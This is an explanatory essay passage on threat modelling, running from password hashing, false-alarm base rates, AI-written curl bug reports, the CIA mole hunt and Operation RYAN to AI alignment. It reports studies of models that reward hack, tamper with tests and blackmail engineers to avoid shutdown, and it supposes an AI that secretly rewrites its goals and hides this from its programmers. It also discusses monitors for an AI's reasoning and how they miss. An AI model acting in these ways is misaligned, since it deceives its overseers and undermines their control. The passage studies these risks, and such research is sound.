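Her example is a file of passwords. An ordinary paranoid imagines someone trying to read the file, so he hides it in a special part of the disk. Then he imagines the attacker finding it, so he encrypts it and hides the key somewhere else. He could go on to encrypt the key and hide a second key, but an attacker who can read the whole disk will get the file and every key. Each hiding place also needs more code, which may contain the mistake that lets the attacker in.

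Coral would stop storing the passwords. The computer can instead store a hash of each one, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. When someone logs in, the computer repeats the calculation on what they type and compares the results. An attacker who reads the file gets only hashes, so the defender no longer has to assume that nobody can read the disk. Coral would still protect the disk as a second line of defence.

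The dialogue also quotes a true story from the blog *Freedom to Tinker*. Companies that didn't want replies to their emails often gave a false return address at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Somebody registered it and began receiving their stray mail, including bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. A company with enough imagination could have foreseen this, but it could also have protected itself without foreseeing it, by never sending mail from an address it didn't control.

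Removing an assumption protects the defender from attackers she has never thought of and gives her less reason to invent elaborate ones. It is hard to know when to stop, because a large system rests on thousands of assumptions and, according to Coral, someone with the security mindset never quite relaxes. Shostack describes colleagues who are haunted by dangers that appear only when several systems interact. They study ever larger parts of the whole, over which their own team has less influence, so a smaller share of their analysis leads to anything. The security mindset is most useful where removing an assumption takes little effort, as with the hashes and the return address.

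### When most alarms are false

Defenders who can't block an attack in advance may try to detect it. A detector can be very accurate and still raise almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose that one event in 100,000 on a network is hostile, and that a detector catches 99% of hostile events and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless ones. In symbols, the probability that an alarm is real is

0.00001 × 0.99 / (0.00001 × 0.99 + 0.99999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.0098

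or about 1%. Among ten million events, 100 are hostile and the detector catches 99 of them. It also raises about 10,000 alarms about nothing.

| False alarms among harmless events | False alarms per 10 million events | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99 | 50% |

In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argues that designers should concentrate on reducing false alarms, because catching the last missed attack would barely change the share of alarms that are false. He pictured a small office with 100,000 events a day, two of them attacks. He chose these figures by judgement because real counts of attacks were hard to get. A detector that caught both attacks but had a 0.1% false alarm rate would raise about 100 false alarms a day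 and two real ones.

An alarm that is 99% likely to be false can still be worth checking. For example, it might raise the probability of an attack from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. If a check costs $50 and catching an attack saves $10,000, checking the alarm saves about $50 on average after the cost of the check. If catching an attack saves only $1,000, checking loses about $40 on average.

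This calculation assumes that a person checks the ten-thousandth alarm as carefully as the first. Axelsson doubted this. No one had run experiments on computer security staff, but studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most stop trusting a device when half its alarms are false. Attackers can exploit this distrust. Axelsson cites a 1948 book for the old advice to break into a building while it is in normal use, when guards will probably assume the alarm is another mistake.

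### Bug reports written by AI

Since 2025, maintainers of free software have faced a similar flood of reports from people who use AI models to search programs for flaws. These people report the flaws as vulnerabilities, meaning that an attacker could exploit them. Each report therefore includes a model of an adversary, and a maintainer has to find out whether that adversary could do what the report describes.

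The best records come from curl, a program for transferring data. It has perhaps thirty billion installations, according to *The pressure* (2026) by its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. In earlier years, more than 15% of the reports to curl described real vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the share fell below 5%. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) examines one report that cited a function that did not exist and a crash that never happened. The project had paid over $100,000 in rewards for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since 2019, but it stopped paying them at the end of January 2026.

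The invented reports then largely disappeared. Stenberg reported in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that by April about 15% or 16% of reports again described real vulnerabilities, though reports were arriving at twice the 2025 rate. Developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they had seen the same trend. In October, he wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were "typically accurate and correct", but far too long.

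Most of them still exaggerate the danger. In November 2026, a scanning service run by Anthropic sent curl a list of 45 vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and found that three weren't bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the vulnerability it described. The difference is partly due to the project's recent adoption of a stricter definition of a vulnerability. But Stenberg also complains that AI models combine options in ways no real user would. An attack that depends on such a combination is a kind of movie-plot threat, even though the bug is real.

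Google's experience in 2026 was worse. According to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026), Google stopped accepting most new vulnerability reports under its reward programme for open-source software after 1 October, and said that the "vast majority" of automated submissions were invalid. Google was still paying for reports and curl was not, which fits Stenberg's suspicion that the rewards attracted junk. But AI tools also improved around the time curl stopped paying, so the money may not explain the whole difference.

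Finding a possible flaw now costs far less than judging it. Stenberg's slides quote an estimate by Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much, not counting repairs. Valsorda (2026), in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, argues that outsiders' reports have lost much of their value because maintainers can run the same models themselves and have to sort the results either way. He adds that attackers probably have to sort through their results too.

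Someone therefore has to sort the results before the maintainers see them. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which reviewers reduced thousands of raw findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.

### Defences turned against their owners

A defence is a rule for responding to suspicious behaviour, and an attacker who knows the rule can trigger it on purpose. Many websites lock an account after several wrong passwords to stop people from guessing. Suppose the dental practice locks the diary for half an hour after five wrong attempts. Anyone who knows the receptionist's username can then keep her out all day with 240 wrong guesses. Stricter rules are easier to abuse. A common compromise is to make each further guess slower, or to block the source of the guesses instead of the account.

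Automatic filters have the same weakness. Some systems defend against new computer worms by finding what suspicious messages have in common and blocking all traffic that contains it. *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation* (Chung and Mok, 2006) showed that an attacker can send traffic that looks like a worm but includes pieces of ordinary requests. The system then blocks ordinary requests that contain those pieces, much as an allergic person's immune system reacts to pollen.

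Chung and Mok (2007) argued that testing each new filter on a collection of normal traffic before using it doesn't solve the problem, and devised two attacks that such a test can't stop if normal traffic has certain common features. For instance, a collection made last month can't contain a page that the website will publish tomorrow. The system's designers let it block traffic without human approval because worms spread faster than people can react, so an attacker who can mislead the system can use it to block normal traffic.

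A defence can also do damage when no attacker is involved. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency (NSA), among others. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. But the US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to hurried patching of flaws that AI had found. Those flaws were real, so the NSA was not reacting to an imaginary danger. The outage doesn't show whether the hurry was a mistake, because that depends on how soon an attacker would have used the flaws.

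### The CIA's search for a mole

Suspicion can also grow without new evidence. James Angleton, who ran the CIA's counterintelligence staff from 1954 to 1974, had good reason to be wary, because his friend Kim Philby, a senior British intelligence officer, had turned out to be a Soviet agent. In December 1961, a KGB officer named Anatoliy Golitsyn defected and told the CIA that the KGB had a mole inside the agency. Angleton believed both this claim and Golitsyn's warning that the KGB would send false defectors to discredit him.

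In 1964 another KGB officer, Yuri Nosenko, defected and contradicted parts of Golitsyn's story. This made him look like one of the fake defectors to those who trusted Golitsyn. The CIA's Soviet division held Nosenko in harsh solitary confinement for more than three years, but he never confessed to being a plant.

A false defector would contradict Golitsyn, but so would a genuine one if Golitsyn was wrong. If both are about equally likely to contradict him, then by Bayes' rule a contradiction shouldn't change anyone's opinion of the defector. Golitsyn's supporters counted it as evidence of a plot, so every honest witness who disagreed with him made the plot seem larger. Like the over-mentalizing receiver, they could explain almost anything by assuming a cunning enough opponent.

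The CIA also investigated dozens of its own officers, some partly because their surnames began with K, as Golitsyn thought the mole's did. David Wise's *Molehunt* (1992), which relies heavily on interviews, describes how the search damaged the careers of loyal officers and found no mole on the staff. In 1980 Congress passed a law that allowed the CIA to compensate some of these officers. One of Angleton's subordinates, Clare Edward Petty, eventually suspected that Angleton was the mole.

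Historians still disagree about parts of the story, including how badly the hunt disrupted the CIA's work against the Soviet Union. The CIA decided in the late 1960s that Nosenko was genuine. John Hart's internal study *The Monster Plot* (1976), since declassified, and CIA analyst Richards Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) both supported that decision. One test Heuer describes is to ask how much a deception would have damaged the KGB, given how much true information its supposed agent handed over. This is a useful check on theories about cunning enemies because it considers whether the plotters would have had good reason to carry out the plot. But Tennent Bagley, who had handled Nosenko's case, still argued in *Spy Wars* (2007) that Nosenko was a plant.

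### Operation RYAN

The KGB had a similar problem. In 1981 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, announced a programme to look for signs that the United States and its allies were preparing a surprise nuclear attack. It became known as RYAN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack. Many of the details come from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for British intelligence. He and the historian Christopher Andrew published some of the orders in *Comrade Kryuchkov's Instructions* (1991).

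The orders required officers in London to watch for lights burning late in government buildings, unusual numbers of parked cars and a rise in the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are not paid. Most of the other signs have many innocent causes, so Axelsson's problem applies to them in an extreme form. Preparations for a surprise nuclear attack are so rare that almost every light burning late in a ministry is on because somebody is working.

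According to Gordievsky, officers abroad mostly didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway, because Moscow had asked for them, and the reports then gave Moscow more reason to worry. An analyst who receives ten such reports may mistake them for ten independent pieces of evidence, even though they were all written to answer the same request from him.

Accounts differ on how dangerous this became. In November 1983 NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83, and the Soviet Union put some of its aircraft on alert. A US intelligence estimate of 1984 concluded that Soviet leaders had not seen a genuine danger of imminent war. But in a 1990 report, declassified in 2015, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger".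 The historian Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), used archives from the former Warsaw Pact to argue that Soviet leaders never seriously feared an attack during the exercise.

RYAN certainly existed, and it encouraged officers to send misleading reports. Whether it brought war closer depends on whether the leaders believed those reports, and the evidence that they did is much weaker. If Miles is right, the main harm was wasted effort.

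### Warnings that proved right

Soviet leaders had a reason to want a programme like RYAN. In June 1941 Stalin had dismissed repeated warnings that Germany was about to invade, and the attack caught his army badly unprepared. His distrust of Britain contributed to this mistake, because he discounted some of the warnings when he suspected that Britain was trying to trick him into a war with Germany.

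In the 1980s the CIA made the opposite mistake to Angleton's. In 1985 and 1986 it lost nearly all its important agents in the Soviet Union. A mole was one possible explanation, and Aldrich Ames, an officer in the CIA's Soviet division, had in fact begun selling their names to the KGB in 1985. He bought a house for $540,000 in cash, but the FBI didn't arrest him until 1994. The Senate Intelligence Committee severely criticised the CIA for taking so long. Some former officers have blamed part of the delay on a reaction against Angleton, whose false alarms still made the idea of a mole embarrassing long after his search had ended.

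In October 2026, amid a flood of minor flaws, curl's maintainers brought forward a release after a report of what Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, called "a rather significant flaw". It was the first the project had rated high since 2023. The release eventually dealt with 24 vulnerabilities, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 16, 2026*, noted that someone had proved one of them could let an attacker run code on a victim's computer, though only if the victim had a long run of bad luck. Maintainers who had stopped reading reports in 2025, when fewer than one in twenty was real, would have missed the serious flaw.

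A developer of the program HAProxy, commenting on *High-Quality Chaos*, pointed out that some of the bugs now being found are over ten years old, and that a new feature could one day turn a harmless bug into a vulnerability. He would rather fix minor bugs early than argue about whether they are dangerous. That works for a project with enough developers to fix them.

### Setting limits

Practitioners limit threat modelling partly by narrowing its subject. Shostack prefers "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?", because the second question can lead a team to reopen decisions about the whole system. He suggests that a mobile app's developers consider threats to the app and leave the servers to the team that runs them. The two teams may then miss threats that arise only when the app and servers interact, so he would like them to share their findings.

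Teams also have to decide how much threat modelling is enough. In the Manifesto's version, the fourth question is whether the team did a "good enough" job. Shostack thinks this helps beginners, but finds it hard to say what good enough means over the long term. He suggests looking at results, such as whether outside testers are finding fewer or less serious problems than before. He also values a record of what a team has decided not to do and why, so that the team doesn't have the same argument again.

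Curl's maintainers set limits under more pressure, with about ten new reports arriving a day in one week of October 2026, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. They couldn't ignore minor vulnerabilities, because if the project refuses to enter a real one in the public register, an appeals process allows someone else to do it. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) explains that from 26 October they instead handled everything below high severity in public, where anyone could help assess and fix it. They also decided to reject more reports of problems that would never hurt a real user.

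Handling minor flaws in public gives attackers a little longer to exploit them before a fix is ready, and Stenberg accepts this because the flaws are "not terrible". A reporter might also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. Stenberg considers this unlikely because researchers almost never understate their findings.

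## Should a bounded agent refuse to model some adversaries?

Curl's maintainers have to read a report about an attacker before they can dismiss it. A stricter agent could refuse to think about certain adversaries at all. Yudkowsky recommends this for early AI systems in *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an entry on Arbital, a reference site that covers AI alignment. He thinks developers should design an AI not to think about alien civilisations that might contain superintelligences or run simulations, unless the developers are extremely confident that the AI is robust and shares human values.

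### Four dangers

An AI that tried to predict a hostile superintelligence in detail might have to run something very like one. The simulated mind could then look for ways to influence the AI running it, and so affect the outside world. Yudkowsky thinks we should not want a hostile superintelligence nearby, even one that exists only inside an AI's model.

The AI might also come to believe that it is in a simulation, as Matolcsi's Oracle did. This could change what it does even if its goals stay the same. Suppose an AI's goal is to do what its programmers want, and it identifies them as whoever causes the keystrokes it receives. If it decides that simulators probably cause those keystrokes, it will start serving the simulators. The simulators don't have to do anything, or even exist, because the harm comes from the AI's own model.

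In Yudkowsky's example of blackmail, an AI models a paperclip maximiser, a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. The AI concludes that the maximiser will do something very bad unless the AI immediately rewrites its own goals to favour paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. People who worry about Roko's basilisk know far too little about the threatener for its threat to work, but a very capable AI might know enough.

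Finally, an AI that modelled an alien civilisation closely enough might create conscious beings and then mistreat them. Yudkowsky calls this "mindcrime". The victims would be the simulated beings rather than the AI, so the model is a weakness only for an agent that cares about them.

An AI that can't model a dangerous mind, or can't reason about decisions in the way FDT requires, is fairly safe from this kind of harm. Yudkowsky thinks more capable AIs can manage without such thoughts, because no known task requires them. He makes an exception for what he calls a Sovereign, an AI that acts autonomously on its own judgement.

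### Is the danger worth a rule?

A commenter on Arbital found the danger from a simulated mind "really unconcerning" and gave three reasons. First, speculating about aliens would matter only if it were the best available way to make an AI powerful, and a project that slow would already have failed for other reasons. Second, an AI with enough computing power to simulate a superintelligence would also be thinking about how to think, so developers would need it to judge its own robustness accurately, a problem they have to solve anyway. Third, raising strange dangers on thin evidence makes people less likely to listen to warnings about strange dangers that are real.

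Yudkowsky answered that he was worried about an AI whose safety comes from limits on its goals. Such an AI might have enormous computing power but use only a fraction of it, because its goals don't require more. A hostile mind that it models may be smaller than the AI but has no such limits. He agreed that he wouldn't start with this danger when talking to people who already struggled to take the subject seriously.

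His answer deals with the commenter's first reason, since an AI might start thinking about aliens while working on something else. It is a weaker reply to the second. An AI that knew how far it could trust its own thinking would avoid dangerous simulations without a special rule, and one that didn't would be unsafe in many other ways. The answer also assumes that a simulated mind could take control of the AI simulating it, but a detective can usually predict what a burglar will do without adopting the burglar's aims.

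### Training a model on stories about hostile AI

Language models offer a partial test of whether describing a hostile mind can produce one. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then train it further to be helpful and safe. Some of the pretraining text describes AIs that deceive people or seize power, so researchers have asked whether learning to predict it makes the model more likely to behave that way.

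In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues reported an early experiment at Anthropic in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They wrote documents describing a fictional world in which Anthropic's model Claude often reward hacks, meaning it gets a high score without doing what the task was meant to achieve. The documents discussed this behaviour but never demonstrated it. After training on them, the largest model tested hacked its reward in 9.1% of cases, up from 4.7%, though one smaller model showed no increase. Training on documents about a Claude that never reward hacks lowered the largest model's rate to 3.5%. Realistic safety training then removed nearly all of the increase in the worst behaviour, such as deception and tampering with the tests that graded the model's work.

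In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a model from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. One learned from ordinary web text, and another from the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two learned from ordinary text plus millions of invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. Each set made up about 1% of the training text.

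The researchers then asked each model to choose between a good and a bad action in thousands of scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. Some scenarios came from articles and blog posts, and the invented documents covered similar situations. Others came from a textbook that the researchers had kept out of the invented documents.

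| Training text | Bad choices, article questions | Bad choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The extra hostile stories did little harm, and none on the textbook questions. After safety training, the model trained on them did better than the one trained on ordinary text. The good stories had a much larger and lasting effect. After the same safety training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. The forum version of *Alignment Pretraining* reports that further training on harmless material moved the models back towards their rates before safety training.

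These were small models answering questions with two options, and pretraining was too expensive for the researchers to repeat each run. OpenAI tried some of the same documents on a model the size of its o4-mini and reported the results in March 2026 in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* The good and bad stories still shifted the model's answers to Tice and colleagues' questions in the expected directions, but by less. On more realistic tests, including tasks where the model acted as an agent, the difference mostly vanished after training in reasoning. On one test of concern for people's welfare, the model that had read about badly behaved AIs did better. OpenAI suggests that reading about the subject at all may have made such failures easier for the model to notice.

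Anthropic's work on blackmail comes closer to Yudkowsky's worry. In fictional tests, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute this mainly to safety training that had covered conversations but hardly any tasks in which the model used tools. They think the model treated the prompt for such a task as the opening of a dramatic story and did what it expected an AI in a story to do. In a related test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

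The renamed AI is the best evidence here that a model can slip from predicting a character to acting as that character. But that character came from fiction in the model's training data, and it was an AI assistant, the same role the model was playing. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI constructs a hostile superintelligence, an agent different from itself, while thinking about another problem. The experiments support a weaker concern, that an AI's expectations about how AIs behave can affect its own behaviour when its safety training doesn't cover the situation. Nothing in them suggests that a character inside a model formed its own plan to escape.

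Two experiments bear on whether ignorance is the best protection. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, many of the good stories showed an AI considering a harmful act and deciding against it. Training on the good stories worked better than filtering out talk of AI, although the stories had the advantage of covering the situations in the article questions. Kutasov and colleagues found that including the reasons for a response also helped. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a temptation to misbehave reduced its misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, while examples that also explained the choice reduced it to about 3%.

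Training documents have limits as a remedy, however. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tested whether portraying reward hacking as more innocent would stop it from leading to other kinds of bad behaviour. Researchers trained the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws in tests, but this did not prevent the wider misbehaviour.

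*Consider keeping your threat models private* argues from Hu and colleagues' result that publishing descriptions of how AI might do harm could make AI more likely to do it. Later results make this look like a poor reason for secrecy. Tice and colleagues added about five billion tokens (words or parts of words) of hostile stories to pretraining and raised the rate of bad choices by only six percentage points. A few forum posts would presumably have far less effect, and developers can use such posts to test their systems.

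### Five policies

A ban on modelling is one of several ways an agent could deal with adversaries it would rather not meet, even in thought:

- **Never model.** The agent doesn't think about the adversary, or stops as soon as it notices that it has begun.
- **Model only coarsely.** It keeps a rough idea of the adversary, such as "somebody might want money and punish refusal", but doesn't work out that adversary's reasoning in detail.
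- **Commit first and look later.** It fixes a particular demand or refusal before it learns anything about the adversary.
- **Model freely but fix the response in advance.** It thinks as much as it likes, but under a rule that says how it will respond to whatever it finds.
- **Postpone.** It leaves the question to a successor, or to its own later self, that knows more.

The table sets each policy against the four routes by which modelling an adversary can harm an agent.

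| Policy | Inviting threats | Capture of belief | Mistaking harmless acts for attacks | Cost of defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never model | Protects if threateners know about the ban and pick their targets | Protects as long as the ban holds | Removes one suspect, but the agent may blame another | Saves thought, leaves the agent unprepared |
| Model only coarsely | Helps if the demand is hard to work out | Helps little if a rough guess attaches a huge harm to a tiny chance | May hurt, because a vague enemy fits almost any evidence | Low |
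| Commit first, look later | Protects against good forecasters, but risks a clash with others who did the same | Doesn't help, since a commitment leaves beliefs alone | Hurts if the agent has bound itself to retaliate | Low at first, high if the commitment was foolish |
| Model freely, fix the response | Protects if others can verify the rule | Helps only if the rule allows for corrupted beliefs | Helps if the rule requires good evidence before retaliation | High, because the agent still does all the thinking |
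| Postpone | Protects only until somebody demands an answer | Delays the harm | Helps, because the agent doesn't retaliate meanwhile | Low now, but the successor has to pay |

Coarse modelling also protects well against two of Yudkowsky's dangers that aren't in the table, because a rough description of a superintelligence contains no mind that could escape or suffer. It's less reliable against blackmail, because a short argument about what a threatener wants might convey a demand without any simulation, much as Drescher's predictor worked without one.

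### Recognising a forbidden thought

To enforce a ban on modelling certain adversaries, one has to say what it covers. Arbital's companion entry *Epistemic exclusion*, on keeping an AI from knowing a particular fact, asks how to build an AI that predicts everything well except what is in your basement. The basement affects the electricity bill, the smell in the hall and what you bought at the hardware shop. An AI built to predict those will probably construct something that isn't officially a model of the basement but serves the same purpose.

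The same problem arises in mathematics. Suppose a mathematician must never know whether 333 is prime. She must avoid adding up its digits, since their sum, 9, shows that 333 is divisible by 3. She must also avoid multiplying 3 by 111, or tripling 100, 10 and 1 and adding the results.

A ban on modelling distant superintelligences could distort an AI's answers about the Fermi paradox, the question of why we see no aliens when the universe has so many places for them to live. An astronomer might reasonably ask an AI for the most likely explanations. Suppose an unrestricted AI would give a 50% chance that life is rare, 30% that civilisations destroy themselves early and 20% that superintelligences replace them and stay quiet. If the ban removes the last explanation and the AI rescales the others, it will report a 37.5% chance that civilisations destroy themselves. The astronomer gets an answer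 that is too pessimistic, and she can't tell why from reading it. The AI could say that it has left something out, but to do that it needs to know roughly what it left out.

An outside monitor could recognise when the AI's reasoning turns to hostile superintelligences and stop it. This avoids the trouble people have when they try not to think of a white bear, because the AI doesn't have to check its own thoughts. The monitor still needs a description of what to look for. The description doesn't have to be detailed, but somebody has to model the adversary coarsely to write it, so a strict ban starts to resemble the second policy on the list.

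The monitor will also miss some forbidden thoughts. If it catches 99% of them, and each miss is independent of the others, it has about a 37% chance of catching a hundred in a row. How much a miss matters depends on the danger. A passing thought about aliens is unlikely to simulate a mind in detail, whereas a single argument that the AI is in a simulation might permanently change its behaviour.

*For Limited Superintelligences, Epistemic Exclusion is Harder than Robustness to Logical Exploitation* argues that a ban is also unstable. In its scenario, an AI under a ban finds that it can't do its job without defences against manipulation by other minds, so it reverses the ban. It then has to design those defences without guidance from its developers, whose work on the ban was wasted. The essay recommends giving the AI sound defences from the start, which the AI would have no reason to undo.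 It acknowledges that nobody has said how to do this, and its argument relies on one example. Still, the example shows that an AI intelligent enough to need a ban may also be intelligent enough to see why its developers imposed it, and to disagree with their reasons.

### When ignorance is expensive

As with Bob, ignorance protects an agent only from adversaries that would leave an ignorant target alone. A simple comparison shows where a ban makes sense. Let b be the chance that modelling the adversary leads to a harm H that the agent would otherwise have escaped. Let a be the chance that the adversary acts whether or not the agent thinks about it, and L the loss that the agent could then avoid by preparing. If thinking costs nothing in itself, the agent should refuse to model the adversary if

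b · H > a · L

For a burglar, b is close to zero. If there is a 2% chance of a burglary and a good lock would save $5,000, thinking about burglars is worth $100 before the cost of the lock. For a superintelligence in another galaxy, L may be close to zero, since there's probably nothing a limited AI could do to prepare. Even a small b would then favour Yudkowsky's ban. This is the best argument for the ban, but it supports only a narrow one, because a rival AI on Earth may attack whether or not anyone has modelled it, and preparing for that could save a great deal.

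The comparison can also mislead. Nobody has measured b for a distant superintelligence, and H could be arbitrarily large. An agent that multiplied a guessed probability by an enormous harm could justify refusing to think about almost anything, much as the same reasoning could justify paying Pascal's mugger almost any amount.

### The plan to commit before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (April 2025) defended the third policy. The post imagines that in 2050 people live happily with a friendly artificial superintelligence (ASI) and ask it to simulate ways history might have gone differently. In half the simulations, a paperclip maximiser takes over. It has predicted that people would simulate it, and it tells them that a copy of it elsewhere in the universe will torture simulations of them unless they make paperclips. They check its code, find that it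 would do this, and give in, eventually even agreeing to its demand that humanity die out.

The post's solution was for people to commit, before running any such simulation, never to yield to threats and to answer any harm with half as much harm. The paperclip maximiser would see that it had nothing to gain and leave them alone.

This leaves the problem of commitment races, but according to the post, nobody has to rush. An agent can think about its commitment for as long as it likes, provided it hasn't simulated the other side or used so much computing power that the other side can no longer simulate it. Two intelligent agents would probably settle on demands close to half each.

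The post also proposed a way to contain small mistakes. Suppose two sides each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other has above 49%, then destroys a further half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each side's final share x must satisfy

x = 49 − ½(51 − x)

so each ends up with 47%. The further punishment matters because without it, a side could claim 70% in the hope of meeting a pushover, and be no worse off if it met somebody firm. Small overlaps do limited damage under this rule, but the damage grows quickly. If both sides claimed 60% and each allowed the other 40%, both would be left with 20%.

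On 13 April, the writer added that an agent working out what to commit to might accidentally imagine the other side accurately enough to become vulnerable to its threats. This is another form of the problem of the forbidden thought, since it's hard to choose a sensible demand without some idea of who will receive it. The writer still gave the solution a 75% chance of working.

Three days later the writer announced a "potentially fatal flaw". Some rivals might be like a rock with an ultimatum painted on it, which nobody can bargain with. To avoid a pointless fight, an agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to a rival that had made itself into a rock before it could have known about the exception. The exception excludes any rival that became a rock because of it, so it seems to give nobody a reason to become one. But if agents reason this way, a rival still gets what it wants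 by committing itself before thinking about them, as long as it doesn't know that this works.

The writer therefore dropped the claim that an agent can easily resist such influence by following the advice "just don't simulate the other until you commit". The writer kept a weaker claim, that the rule about the pie can stop a slight overlap from becoming a disaster.

A commenter had offered a different reason to expect fair outcomes. Refusing a rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even if the rock can no longer change its mind. And if unfair bargainers often disguised themselves as harmless rocks, other agents would learn to suspect every rock and the disguise would stop working. The writer thought this might be better than the original argument, but wondered how a complex mind's refusal could influence a rival too simple to simulate that mind. One answer is that even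 a complex mind may decide by simple rules that a simpler one can foresee. That seems right for rivals that think about others, but it doesn't help against the ones that caused the problem, which never do.

### Agents that no information can harm

If committing blindly is risky and a ban on modelling some adversaries is not fully effective, an agent might instead aim to be safe whatever it learns. One reply to Soto proposed a design for this that uses the fourth policy on the list.

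In Chicken, the agent would first try to agree on a joint plan, such as tossing a coin to decide who swerves, which gives each driver an average of 0. If it learns that the other driver has committed himself to going straight, it goes straight just often enough to leave him worse off than the coin toss would have, and otherwise swerves. With the payoffs used earlier, one time in ten is enough, because he then averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10, or −0.1.

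Under this rule, the agent averages −1.9 against such a driver, compared with −1 if it always swerves. So the rule is worthwhile only if it leads enough drivers to take the coin. If a fraction d of would-be bullies do so, the agent averages −1.9(1 − d), which is better than −1 when d is above about 47%.

Others also gain from studying an agent like this, because they find that it offers to cooperate. This gives them less reason to avoid studying it, or to commit to a strategy before they do. A ban on modelling does not have this effect on them.

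Agents with different ideas of fairness can still clash under this design. Soto's objection also still applies, because the agent may start out wrong about how many bullies will respond. The rule does keep the agent's knowledge of the other driver from being used against it, but it does not prevent capture of belief. An agent wrongly convinced that it lives in a simulation would still follow the rule, but would act on that false belief.

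### Leaving it to a successor

Since nobody knows which rule is right, people might leave the choice to later AIs that understand bargaining and decision theory better. In the meantime, an early AI could decline to respond to imagined threats, make no permanent commitments and continue its work. This is the easiest policy to follow, and it's probably the best one for a limited AI that no one has threatened.

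DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that people shouldn't postpone everything. An AI that shares its developers' aims may still have to make irreversible decisions, and some of these depend on what counts as a catastrophic mistake. No experiment or later result can settle that question, so AIs won't necessarily reach the view that people would hold after careful thought. Committing to a bargaining policy is one such decision, because an AI that ends up in a ruinous fight might see nothing to regret.

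An AI could also be excellent at science and engineering but still handle commitments badly, because single-agent problems give it little practice in dealing with a rival that is predicting it. Developers could do damage early by training an AI to insist on one standard of fairness. If it makes binding commitments on that basis, a wiser successor will inherit them. And some useful commitments, such as a verifiable promise to cooperate, may take so long to make credible that somebody has to start early.

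People can act on these reasons without first solving decision theory. They can work out which early commitments would be dangerous, and tell AIs to consult people before acting on an argument about distant threateners or irrevocable bargains. The people consulted will need to have studied such arguments themselves, so a ban on studying them that suits the AI can't extend to everyone responsible for it.
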